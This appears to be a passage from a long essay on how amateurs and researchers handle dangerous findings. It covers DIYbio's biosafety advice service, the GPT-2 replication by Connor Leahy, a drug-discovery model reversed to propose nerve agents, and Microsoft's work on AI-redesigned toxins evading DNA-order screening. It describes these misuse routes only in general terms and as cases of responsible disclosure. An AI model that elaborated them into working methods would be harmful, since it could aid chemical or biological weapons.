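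The service was small. Bobe (2013) announced it on the DIYbio mailing list in *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, with a panel of three experts, and the first answer appeared eleven days later. By July it had a backlog of questions. Bobe recruited for the panel at a conference of biosafety professionals that October, and by February 2014 it had 14 members. In late March he reported that the panel had answered six questions over the previous few weeks.

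The archive, *Ask a biosafety professional your question*, contains practical questions about matters like nitrogen gas in a small room. One of the first came from BioCurious, a community laboratory in California, where a group wanted to print tissue with a machine that worked like an inkjet printer. The laboratory had already refused to let them use mammalian cells and wanted to know whether amphibian or reptile cells would be safe. The adviser replied that they would be, with gloves, handwashing and a way to disinfect the printer. The person who asked had admitted to being out of their depth, an example of the principle of modesty.

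The service would have been a poor fit for a member with a dangerous result, because it published its answers so that other people could learn from them. Some users wanted it to be more open still. Cowell suggested also posting the questions to the mailing list, so that everyone could research and discuss them while waiting for the experts. That is a fine idea for a question about nitrogen, but a member who wanted confidential advice about an accidental discovery would end up publishing it.

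Some members were also afraid to ask. In the mailing list exchange *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (2014), Marc Juul warned that the service could bring people "a visit from the authorities" because it was not in itself anonymous. Bobe answered that nobody had to leave contact details. However, advisers cannot ask follow-up questions of someone they cannot reach. According to the closure notice, also titled *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, the panel often knew little about a stranger's workspace, which made some questions hard to answer.

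Mehlman and colleagues report that the service ended because of the cost of liability insurance. The volunteers were unpaid, but someone still had to cover the risk that a person would get hurt following their advice. The notice refers people with questions to a sympathetic professional at a local university or to a professional association. Amateurs had roughly the same options before 2013.

### The FBI and the community laboratories

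After the raids, the FBI changed its approach. According to Mehlman and colleagues, it began sending observers to DIYbio meetings in 2009 and later moved towards cooperation. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on the mailing list were spammers and 70% were law-enforcement officials. The bureau brought agents and prominent amateurs together at conferences in 2011 and 2012 and paid for people to attend the second. Grushkin and colleagues found that by 2013 most directors of American community laboratories had a contact at the FBI.

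Because of these contacts, a director who noticed something suspicious knew whom to call, and an agent who had visited the laboratory was less likely to overreact to a false alarm. But the FBI was interested mainly in people who might do harm. A member with a worrying result and no bad intentions might reasonably have hesitated to tell an agency that had raided basements a few years earlier.

Notes of the July 2011 meeting with the FBI, posted on diyhpl.us (2011), record one participant's objection that DIYbio was really just an internet group and that a code of ethics would mislead law enforcement. A code suggests that an organisation can answer for its members, but DIYbio.org had a mailing list that anyone could join.

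The community laboratories had more control because they could restrict access. At Genspace in Brooklyn, directors assessed each new member and project, and consulted outside professors and biosafety officers when they lacked the expertise. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes how BioCurious required a safety orientation for everyone who worked with biological materials, whatever their qualifications. The BioCurious safety committee could change or reject experiments. Most such laboratories allowed only work at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest level, for organisms that pose no significant health risk.

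How far this reached depends on how many amateurs worked in such places. The first survey to cover this was the Wilson Center's, which Grushkin and colleagues ran online from January to March 2013. It had 359 respondents, though not all of them answered every question. Of those who said where they worked, 92% worked at least partly in group spaces, such as community laboratories, electronics workshops and professional laboratories, and 8%, or 23 people, worked only at home. On a five-point scale from complete privacy to complete transparency, 73% chose one of the two most open answers. Three-quarters opposed additional government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in the future.

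The survey is good evidence about people active in the community but weaker evidence about everyone else, because people who work alone and value privacy are the least likely to see or fill in an online questionnaire. Two of the three authors were also insiders, since Grushkin had co-founded Genspace and Kuiken had convened the meetings on the codes.

In the 2013 survey, 19% of respondents had a doctorate or equivalent degree and 27% had a master's, though not necessarily in biology. Eireiner (2025), in *Extra-institutional science*, surveyed 152 people in 2021 and found that 76% held a natural science degree or were studying for one. Both surveys suggest more formal training than Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* assumes, which bases its safety concerns partly on the claim that most DIY biologists have little or none. Some of the movement's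 good record may therefore come from habits its members learned at universities.

### Self-experiments in public

The best-known challenge to these norms came from Josiah Zayner, a biologist who sold gene-editing kits to the public. The kits used CRISPR, a technique that alters DNA far more cheaply and precisely than older methods. When Zayner raised money for the kits in late 2015, Kuiken objected that the campaign did not seem to comply with the DIYbio code because its video showed laboratory dishes stored beside food in a refrigerator. The campaign still raised more than $62,000, six times its target.

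In 2017 Zayner injected himself with CRISPR material during a live broadcast, in an unsuccessful attempt to grow more muscle. Another biohacker broadcast himself injecting an experimental herpes treatment in 2018. Both men fully met the codes' standard of transparency. They could also claim a peaceful purpose, and each put only himself at risk. Critics could appeal only to the codes' three words about safe practices and to the worry that viewers would copy what they saw.

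Regulators responded mostly by restricting sales. The US Food and Drug Administration stated in 2017 that selling gene therapies or kits for self-administration without its approval was illegal, but by 2023 it had taken no enforcement action against any individual. In response to Zayner's broadcast, California passed a law in 2019 requiring gene therapy kits to carry a warning that they are not for self-administration. *MIT Technology Review* found that no product then on sale met the law's definition. Germany already had a stricter rule banning gene editing outside licensed laboratories.

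Community laboratories could act faster on their own premises. BioCurious, for example, prohibits members from injecting substances there. But Zayner did not need a community laboratory, and expulsion from one would have meant little to him because he had his own business and audience.

### Later rules, and a test during the pandemic

The community later wrote longer documents. In 2019 its annual summit adopted an ethics document with twelve principles phrased as questions, such as how members could make themselves accountable to people outside the community. In 2020 a group of its biosafety leaders published a handbook of about 250 pages, which recommends that each laboratory appoint someone to screen projects and recruit outside experts for cases that person cannot judge. The handbook comes closer than the codes to naming someone to ask, at least for people who belong to a laboratory. Mehlman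 and colleagues point out that it does not address whether members who learn of a rogue experiment should report it.

*Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes Just One Giant Lab, an online platform where amateurs around the world worked on tests, treatments and vaccines during the pandemic. Its chief executive proposed a biosafety board in March 2020, and by early April ten volunteers had written fifteen pages of guidelines. They could move quickly because many of them had worked on the earlier codes, training and handbook, and already trusted one another.

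The volunteers then disagreed about whether their board should be able to stop a project. Most preferred only to advise. Some doubted that members would accept orders from them, and some feared being liable if a project they had approved went wrong. The platform kept the power to exclude people.

In late 2020 RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making and self-administering a vaccine, explored joining the platform. By then the board was no longer active, and nobody conducted a formal review. After an informal call, RaDVaC stopped taking part. Interviewees told Wexler and colleagues different things about whether the platform had turned the group away, but two thought that written limits on self-testing made it easier to say no.

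The guidelines had less effect on daily work. Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 people who ran projects. Nine knew of the guidelines, but none mentioned using them. Eight of those nine had received a small grant from the platform, which required grant applicants to tick a box promising to follow the guidelines. The three who didn't know of the guidelines had not received a grant. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that amateurs are more likely to learn of a rule when they encounter it while applying for something they want.

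### Codes without enforcement

Critics argue that voluntary codes bind only people who were already willing to behave well. Mehlman and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Thomas Landrain and colleagues, who wanted a "*binding*" way to handle safety. Kuiken concedes that norms will have little effect on people who intend harm. The community's main penalty is exclusion, which cannot affect anyone who never joined.

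The reply is that codes are mainly for people who mean well and are unsure what to do, as accidental discoverers usually are. They need advice more than deterrence, and a community with shared norms can give them someone to ask. Mehlman and colleagues add that harsh regulation could drive experimenters underground, where nobody would see their mistakes. They judged self-governance adequate in 2023, partly because they knew of no dangerous lapses at community laboratories. That is somewhat reassuring, but a community with no clear duty to report lapses may not hear of all of them.

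The reply is also weaker now that the question service has closed. Mehlman and colleagues found that independent experimenters could take questions only to the pandemic platform's chat channels. They proposed a voluntary review board, modelled on the old service, that could keep projects confidential and arrange liability insurance for people who submitted them. Associations of amateur rocketeers already offer their members insurance. Insurance, whose cost closed the first service, would then give people a reason to use the new one. They also recommended an ethical duty to report dangerous experiments, so that members would at least know what others expected of them.

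DIYbio.org overhauled its website in 2026. The two codes remain there as founding documents, and nobody has formally revised them since 2011. *DIY biology a risk in the making*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 64 community laboratories in the network's directory and notes that Britain's scene has shrunk since about 2017. It argues that the old reassurances are failing because AI can supply some of the knowledge that amateurs lack and because an executive order in May 2025 halted a federal plan for screening DNA orders. The post also cites an illegal home laboratory discovered in Las Vegas in 2026. That case shows that someone can set up such a laboratory, but it is weak evidence about hobbyists who join clubs and discuss their projects. A growing number of people inject unapproved peptides at home, using doses they find on online forums. This is a closer parallel to Zayner's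 experiments and involves far more people than a club could supervise.

Professional opinion about amateurs' limits has shifted as well. In 2013 Grushkin and colleagues reported that most DIY biologists were still learning the basics, and that only 13% had synthesised a gene in the previous two years. In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warned biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on people's inexperience in the laboratory as a safeguard. If they are right, the lack of serious accidents so far is less reassuring about the future than it once was.

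### Hobbyists without a laboratory

AI hobbyists have even less contact with other people through their hobby than DIY biologists do. Most DIY biologists in the 2013 survey shared a room with others, and even those who worked at home had to buy materials from somebody, so other people had a chance to notice a problem or offer advice. Someone using a chatbot at home may have no shared workspace or club. The only supplier is the developer, and a person who runs a downloaded model may have no continuing contact even with that company. The 23 people who worked only at home, whom Grushkin and colleagues thought the authorities might find harder to reach, are the closest match in biology to the ordinary AI user.

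A code for AI hobbyists would therefore have trouble reaching them. DIYbio had local groups that could choose delegates to send to London and San Francisco, and its laboratories could require safety training for entry. A man who asks a chatbot about a television show has joined no such group, so he is more likely to learn what to do from the product he is using, much as the pandemic volunteers learned of the guidelines from a grant application.

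A question service might suit AI better than biology in one respect, because a saved chatbot conversation contains much of what an adviser would need to see. The biosafety volunteers struggled because they could not see a stranger's workspace. But the chatbot conversation may also contain the dangerous information, so the service would have to receive it privately and could not publish it with the answer, the way Ask a Biosafety Expert published its questions. The service's advisers would also need insurance.

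## The student who rebuilt GPT-2 and decided not to release it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening passage with a page or more of coherent text. AI researchers at the time normally published their trained models for anyone to download, but OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Four months later Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the model and planned to release it. Leahy copied GPT-2 on purpose rather than discovering it by accident, but he was an amateur with no employer or review board to consult, and he believed he had something that experts thought too dangerous to publish.

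### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It described the decision to withhold the full model as an experiment. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped that the delay would give the field time to discuss what to do.

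Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised many academics' complaints within a day of the announcement. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. EFF, the American digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had made a "unilateral decision" that endangered the custom of open publication. Bostrom and colleagues propose following existing customs as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. In 2019 that would have meant publishing, although a release, unlike a delay, can't be reversed.

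Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with many of those involved and describes two motives inside the company. Some staff were alarmed by what the model wrote. One senior member had used it on a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good it had become. Staff also wanted to practise being cautious. The same person expected caution to look like "a big joke" in 2019, but thought the field needed to start early to be ready when caution mattered.

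In May OpenAI settled on a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger versions over several months and watch for misuse after each one.

### Leahy's reasons

Leahy told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding the model out of corporate greed. He distrusted authority and thought of himself as a "curious hacker". OpenAI's warnings also attracted him because they gave GPT-2 a mystique. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he said. He suspected that the same warnings put off established researchers, who had reputations to protect.

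The project took him about 200 hours. Through a programme for researchers and start-ups, Google gave him free computing that he valued at around $43,000. He had nearly given up for lack of capacity when the programme's staff asked for feedback, heard what he was attempting, and offered him a much larger machine.

On 6 June Leahy published an essay announcing that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum named after his second essay, quotes from both. In the first, he argued that releasing the model might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He was also wary of relying on software to spot fakes, since people would then have to trust the software instead of their own judgement. He asked critics to contact him, promised to read every message, and said he would be happy to say "oops"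 and retract.

The student said most people who replied wanted him to go ahead. Objections came from many places, including a Spanish website about pregnancy. Rowan Zellers, who had led development of a similar model at the University of Washington, shared the essay as evidence against OpenAI's policy, since even an undergraduate could apparently defeat it.

### Two private conversations

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the essay. By the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, who ran the company's policy team, and two of GPT-2's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. They talked for about an hour, and nobody accused him of anything. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in its public announcement, with examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy became less sure of his position but still leaned towards release.

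He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris agreed with Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, because a program that produces babble is a small danger compared with the systems that might follow. But he worried that developers of those later systems would need to be able to take their time without losing out or being mocked for it. OpenAI was trying to establish that custom, which Leahy was about to break by releasing his model.

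This changed Leahy's mind at once. He told Shevlane that he feared becoming a "famous case" for breaking the norm before anyone else did. In his second essay, six days after the first, he announced that he would not release the model, although he still stood by most of what he had written.

Shlegeris's argument worked because it did not require Leahy to agree that GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI had spent an hour trying to convince him of that and failed. This is also the argument's weakness, because almost any release might set a precedent, so it could justify withholding almost anything that somebody else is worried about. The argument is most persuasive when the person asking for time has a definite plan for using it and a date when the restraint will end. In June 2019 OpenAI had such a plan but no end date.

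Commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust* disagreed about how much Leahy's wish for attention explained his decision. One thought he gave way because important people had taken him seriously, and would have released the model out of spite if the same argument had come with insults. Another replied that the friendly call with a prestigious company had not changed his plan, and that he had answered even sarcastic critics thoughtfully. The second view fits the order of events better. Leahy admitted that he built the model partly for attention, but that motive doesn't explain why Shlegeris persuaded him when OpenAI had not.

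The commenters also debated whether Leahy should have gone to OpenAI privately first. One suggested emailing the company, waiting a few days for an answer, and then going public. That would have been more courteous, but Shlegeris confirmed that without the public announcement he would not have had the private conversation with Leahy that settled the matter.

The ultimatum was fairly safe because OpenAI had already publicly described what GPT-2 could do, and Leahy's essay added only that a student could apparently copy it. Someone who finds an unknown capability would reveal much more by announcing it, and would do better to raise it privately first, even though an answer might take longer.

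### A weak copy

Leahy's model was much worse than he had thought when he announced it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, it was weaker than even the small version OpenAI had released in February. Leahy wrote on the page for his code, ConnorJL's *GPT2* (2019), that he could not match the original's performance and did not know why. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little text.

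Releasing the large model would have given a propagandist nothing useful, and Leahy agreed in a comment that holding it back was symbolic. He thought the flawed model might still save time for others trying to build a better one, so his restraint may have slowed them slightly. He withheld only the large model at first, publishing his code and two smaller models. He released the large one, which he called "inferior", after OpenAI released its own.

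Much of the argument that June was about a danger that did not exist. Comparing Leahy's model with the version of GPT-2 that was already public would have shown this before anyone had to decide about release. OpenAI could have offered to help him with the comparison, and any developer can do the same for an amateur who reports something alarming.

### The second pair of students

Other people had copies too. In August, OpenAI released a version about half the size of the full model and reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a full-sized model. These conversations were difficult, partly because it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation.

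On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students in computer science at Brown University, published a replication of the full model. It scored slightly below OpenAI's largest version on most tests and above the version OpenAI had just released. They told Shevlane that they were testing whether staged release could work, and had concluded that an attacker could too easily build the model first. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google and said they had wasted most of it. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

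Before publishing, the two Brown students emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's creators and got no reply. They did not contact the policy team. Leahy had got a quick response after publicly announcing a deadline, while the students' emails probably looked like routine requests for help. Nobody can know whether a call like Leahy's would have changed their minds, but OpenAI missed the chance to try. A company that wants to persuade people privately also has to notice those who don't announce their plans in public.

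The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Its researchers had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other groups together, but not with OpenAI's policy team. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admitted that they had largely been unable to learn how far other groups' replications had got. They recommended that AI organisations build channels for talking to one another about unpublished work.

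### Who decided the date

The unilateralist's curse is usually about whether something gets released, but with GPT-2 the question was when, since OpenAI expected others to catch up. If several people hold a model and each has a release date in mind, the public gets it on the earliest of those dates. Leahy planned to release his copy on 1 July, the Brown students released theirs on 22 August, and OpenAI released its own on 5 November. If Leahy's copy had been as good as he first believed, his decision not to release it would have delayed public access by 52 days. OpenAI's own restraint achieved very little in its last 75 days, because a similar model was already available.

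Shevlane estimates that staged release as a whole caused a longer delay, keeping a comparable model out of a malicious person's reach for about four to seven months. The delay depended on several groups choosing to wait, and it ended when two students released their model.

The dates don't show that the earliest release was a mistake. Gokaslan and Cohen may simply have been right to publish.

The holders were also less independent than they looked, because Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers's team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud computers. Gokaslan explained that Google wanted people to publish work that showed off its hardware, although the Google team that helped the Brown students asked them to release their model quietly. Persuading that team to wait might have delayed replication more than persuading any single student.

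### Overstated danger or useful practice

The evidence mostly supports the critics who thought the danger was overstated. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums and found some people discussing misuse, most of whom showed little technical understanding. They attributed these discussions to press coverage of the original announcement and found that they had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning had apparently created a small attention hazard. The monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who don't plan in public forums.

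Later events support the same conclusion. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, and that much larger ones were free to download. That year, Clark compared the decision to the problem traders have when they are right about what will happen but wrong about when.

OpenAI used the months it gained to give researchers at four universities and institutes access to the larger models, and one group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. Zellers thought withholding the model from most researchers was the greater danger because it slowed work on defences. His team gave its largest model to researchers who asked by email, though it checked them only with a quick web search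 for their names.

The case for practising restraint early depends on whether others copied it, and for a while some did. Hugging Face, which normally favoured openness, held back its larger version until OpenAI released one. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. This was the custom Shlegeris had described to Leahy. According to Shevlane, Google, Microsoft and Facebook also held back some models or parts of them over the following year. Fear of bad publicity seems to have influenced some companies as much as principle did.

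The custom did not last. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the first stage began. Leahy became a leading member of EleutherAI, whose *GPT-Neo* project page set out a plan to replicate a model the size of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and give it to the public for free. That plan is hard to reconcile with the argument that had persuaded him in 2019.

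Practising on a fairly harmless model also gave people who already suspected a publicity stunt a reason to discount the next warning, since they could cite the lack of misuse as proof. An amateur who raises an alarm has less credibility to lose than OpenAI had, and can limit the damage by being open about how uncertain the danger is. OpenAI did this in its first announcement, writing that it was not sure the decision was right.

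## Two AI findings in chemistry and biology: nerve agents and disguised toxins

OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could be used for spam, impersonation and fake news, while two later findings concerned poisons. In 2021 a small American drug company found that its software could design chemical weapons. Two years later, Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that companies that make DNA to order would not recognise them. Both teams set out to see whether this could be done, so neither finding was an accident. But both had to decide whom to tell and what to withhold, and the drug company's scientists were new to security questions.

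### The nerve-agent paper

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The talk was for a conference the laboratory runs every two years on how new science might affect the treaties that ban such weapons.

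Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins admitted in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022) that the company had never before considered that its work could be misused. Its scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health. They were "vaguely aware" of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but did not think these applied to computer-based work. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not led them to consider misuse.

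For the talk, they reversed the goal of a model that normally avoids toxic molecules, and in under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. Fabio Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it "just felt a little surreal" because the work had been no different from designing drugs.

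The team made none of the molecules. After presenting the results at the conference, they wrote a paper and showed it to Spiez Laboratory, which approved it before they submitted it to the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They described the experiment in general terms and withheld the structures of the new molecules and the details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see the method details. Ekins, the company's chief executive, later recalled that the editor and reviewers removed more details after the team had made its own cuts. The team may have left in material that other people thought too risky because scientists learn to write so that others can repeat their work. Someone who posts a finding online has no editor to make further cuts.

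Publication took five months, and the journal mistakenly released the paper before telling the authors. White House officials got in touch that same month. The FBI telephoned, and Ekins received invitations to speak from the US Defense Department and from the organisation in The Hague that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The BBC, *The Economist*, *The Washington Post* and many others covered the story. Several companies and institutes also suggested collaborations or business ideas to the company.

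### Was the paper right to appear?

Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated. A few weeks after publication, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already had enough such weapons. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon also takes skill, equipment and ingredients, and the model had only predicted that the new molecules were toxic. A terrorist able to make an untested compound could presumably make a known toxic one instead.

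The model's rediscovery of real nerve agents suggests that some of its other predictions were right, but it doesn't show how many, and nobody could easily check. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall points out a similar problem with AI-designed toxins, since treaties against biological weapons might forbid the laboratory work needed to test them. The researchers' better reply is that they were describing a risk that would grow, because their software resembled open-source programs that anyone could already get and that would improve.

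That reply makes the other objection harder to answer. If the software was easy to get and the idea had never occurred to specialists, the paper may have given the idea to people who wanted to use it. Bostrom called this an idea hazard, and withholding the method and the molecules did not remove it. The defence is that the industry was unprepared because its specialists had not thought of the idea. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the paper as a "wake-up call" to drug-discovery companies, which would not have heard the warning if the researchers had spoken only to disarmament experts in Switzerland.

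Good evidence shows that officials and scientists paid attention, and there is no public sign that anyone used the idea to do harm, though such use would probably stay hidden. This modestly favours publication. A quieter version, sent to drug companies and governments without a press campaign, might have achieved much of the benefit. Ekins himself is unsure. On a later slide, he credits the paper with increasing engagement on dual use, then asks, "should it have even happened?" He now wants scientists to weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work, and to plan how they will share the results, if at all.

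In 2023 the four authors published ten recommendations. They wanted more ethics training for computing students, and they wanted companies to teach their scientists to recognise possible misuse. They suggested limiting access to powerful models through a waiting list, as OpenAI first did with GPT-3, or through an online service that lets the owner control how people use a model. They also asked scientists to state in their papers how others might misuse the work. Most of this advice is for organisations that build or publish models. For a person who has just found something alarming, the most relevant recommendation is to seek guidance from AI ethics institutes or other experts.

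### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Scientists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, which uses software to check the order for anything dangerous. Horvitz asked a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that this software would miss it. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates their first technical report to 27 October 2023.

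The researchers began with the poison ricin and asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen thousands of altered versions. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that up to 100% went undetected. Jacob Beal, whose team at the research company RTX BBN makes screening software, likewise recalls in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that 10,000 altered versions of a toxin went through "like a hot knife through butter".

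Beal then asked, "Who can we safely tell?", according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The researchers had already gone to the suppliers' chief executives and chief scientists. They also showed the report to a few trusted people in government. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, held up the paper and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

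Horvitz consulted the people who run Microsoft's security, and they pointed him to the coordinated disclosure process that security teams use for a zero-day, a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. In that process, a small emergency team works on the repair in private. Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two.

The first fix dealt with ricin. To find out whether it would work for other toxins, the team, which by now included several makers of screening software, built a much larger test. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the test contained roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Before it was improved, the software flagged nearly all 72 in their original form but did much worse on the redesigned versions. Results varied widely between tools, and the worst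 missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to a *Science* news story that Event Frontier reposted.

After the fixes, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original toxin, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the version of the study that the team released in December 2024. Those designs are the right ones to worry about, but the team selected them by prediction, and 97% is not the detection rate for all 76,000 designs.

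The private phase lasted ten months. Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the improved software. The consortium is an industry body with more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. Its chair, James Diggans of Twist, was on the team and remembers the members as grateful, mainly because they heard about the problem and the solution together. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that the researchers also alerted biosecurity experts in federal agencies before they published.

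### How dangerous were the designs?

As with the nerve agents, nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University thought the risk serious but noted that turning a design into enough working toxin takes expertise, time and money. Daniel McCluskey said there that people should be aware of the risk but not alarmed. Diggans said that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and guessed that the number of people trying to misuse made-to-order DNA might be close to zero.

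Later evidence has been mostly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the fixes largely held up against a harder test, although two of the four screening tools needed further upgrades. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current AI tools may not be good enough to disguise a protein from the improved software while keeping it working. They expect this to change as AI tools improve.

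The danger in 2023 may therefore have been smaller than it looked when Beal's test failed. The team could act without settling that question, because an early fix was quick and would do little harm if the threat turned out to be weak. The nerve-agent researchers could offer only a warning, and its value depended heavily on whether the danger was real.

### Two years deciding what to publish

According to Wittmann, the team had its fix within two weeks and a written paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years working out what the paper could contain. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others thought that nobody should ever share such information.

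The journal *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to repeat the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the submission had left out details to stop the wrong people from repeating it. But reviewers cannot simply trust authors who say their evidence is too dangerous to show. The bird flu papers had raised the same problem, but no agency would take the job of sharing the details selectively.

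This time a Geneva-based non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), agreed to hold the sensitive material and decide who could see it. The paper published in October 2025 contained more information than the December 2024 version because IBBIS could hold the rest.

They sorted the material by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what that person could already get. They published what would make little difference and put the rest into three restricted tiers. The lowest held the redesigned sequences, the next showed which of them the software had caught, and the highest contained the computer code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise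 of secrecy. The rules also allow material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, wanted most applicants to succeed. People without a recognised institution can apply if they have a good explanation for not having one, and IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and a chance to dispute them. These terms are better than amateurs can usually expect, but they must still persuade a committee, and a hobbyist's curiosity may not count as a good enough purpose.

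IBBIS is also less independent than it sounds, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft funds the arrangement. A reader who suspected that the researchers were hiding weak evidence would have to ask a colleague of theirs for permission to check. The committee and the written reasons for refusal reduce this problem but do not remove it. Still, outsiders have a clearer way to check the claims than they had in the botulinum case.

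Other groups have since proposed similar controls. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, apply the idea to AI models. Their publisher, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, plans to define the risk tiers and build a platform to show how managed access could work. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes that governments and funders restrict a narrow set of pathogen data. All of these schemes need someone to decide which information is dangerous enough to restrict, and there is little agreement about that. In a publication of the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, Diggans calls for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard.

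### Someone to tell

Both teams kept their designs on a computer, consulted people in government or close to it, and withheld the most dangerous details. Their findings differed in who could act on them. Anyone who wanted to use a disguised toxin would probably have to order DNA, and a few makers of screening software could improve the check on those orders. The company in Raleigh had found no such checkpoint. Its model had worked as instructed, and changing it would not have affected the similar programs already in circulation. Publication was the easiest way to reach everyone who might need to be more careful.

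An amateur who gets dangerous chemical advice from a company's chatbot can tell the company, but one who gets it from a downloaded model is in a position more like that of the Raleigh scientists. Privately warning the people who control materials or orders may still help, but the amateur would have to work out who they are.

Flaws in DNA screening tools are becoming easier to report. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a flaw in one tool often turns up in others, so a report to a single company may leave the rest exposed. Their consortium, founded in 2024, has already handled more than one such discovery and is setting up a permanent group to coordinate the response. The group is meant for organisations that responsibly test the tools or maintain them, so a lone hobbyist would need someone to pass the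 report on.

### Without Microsoft's contacts

Much of what Horvitz did is out of an amateur's reach, including getting a chief executive to connect him with the right person, taking advice from Microsoft's security staff, and paying a non-profit to guard a dataset permanently. Diggans says his first reaction was gratitude and excitement, but he was hearing from one of the world's largest technology companies. If a stranger had sent him the same file, he might have worried more about the stranger than about the flaw.

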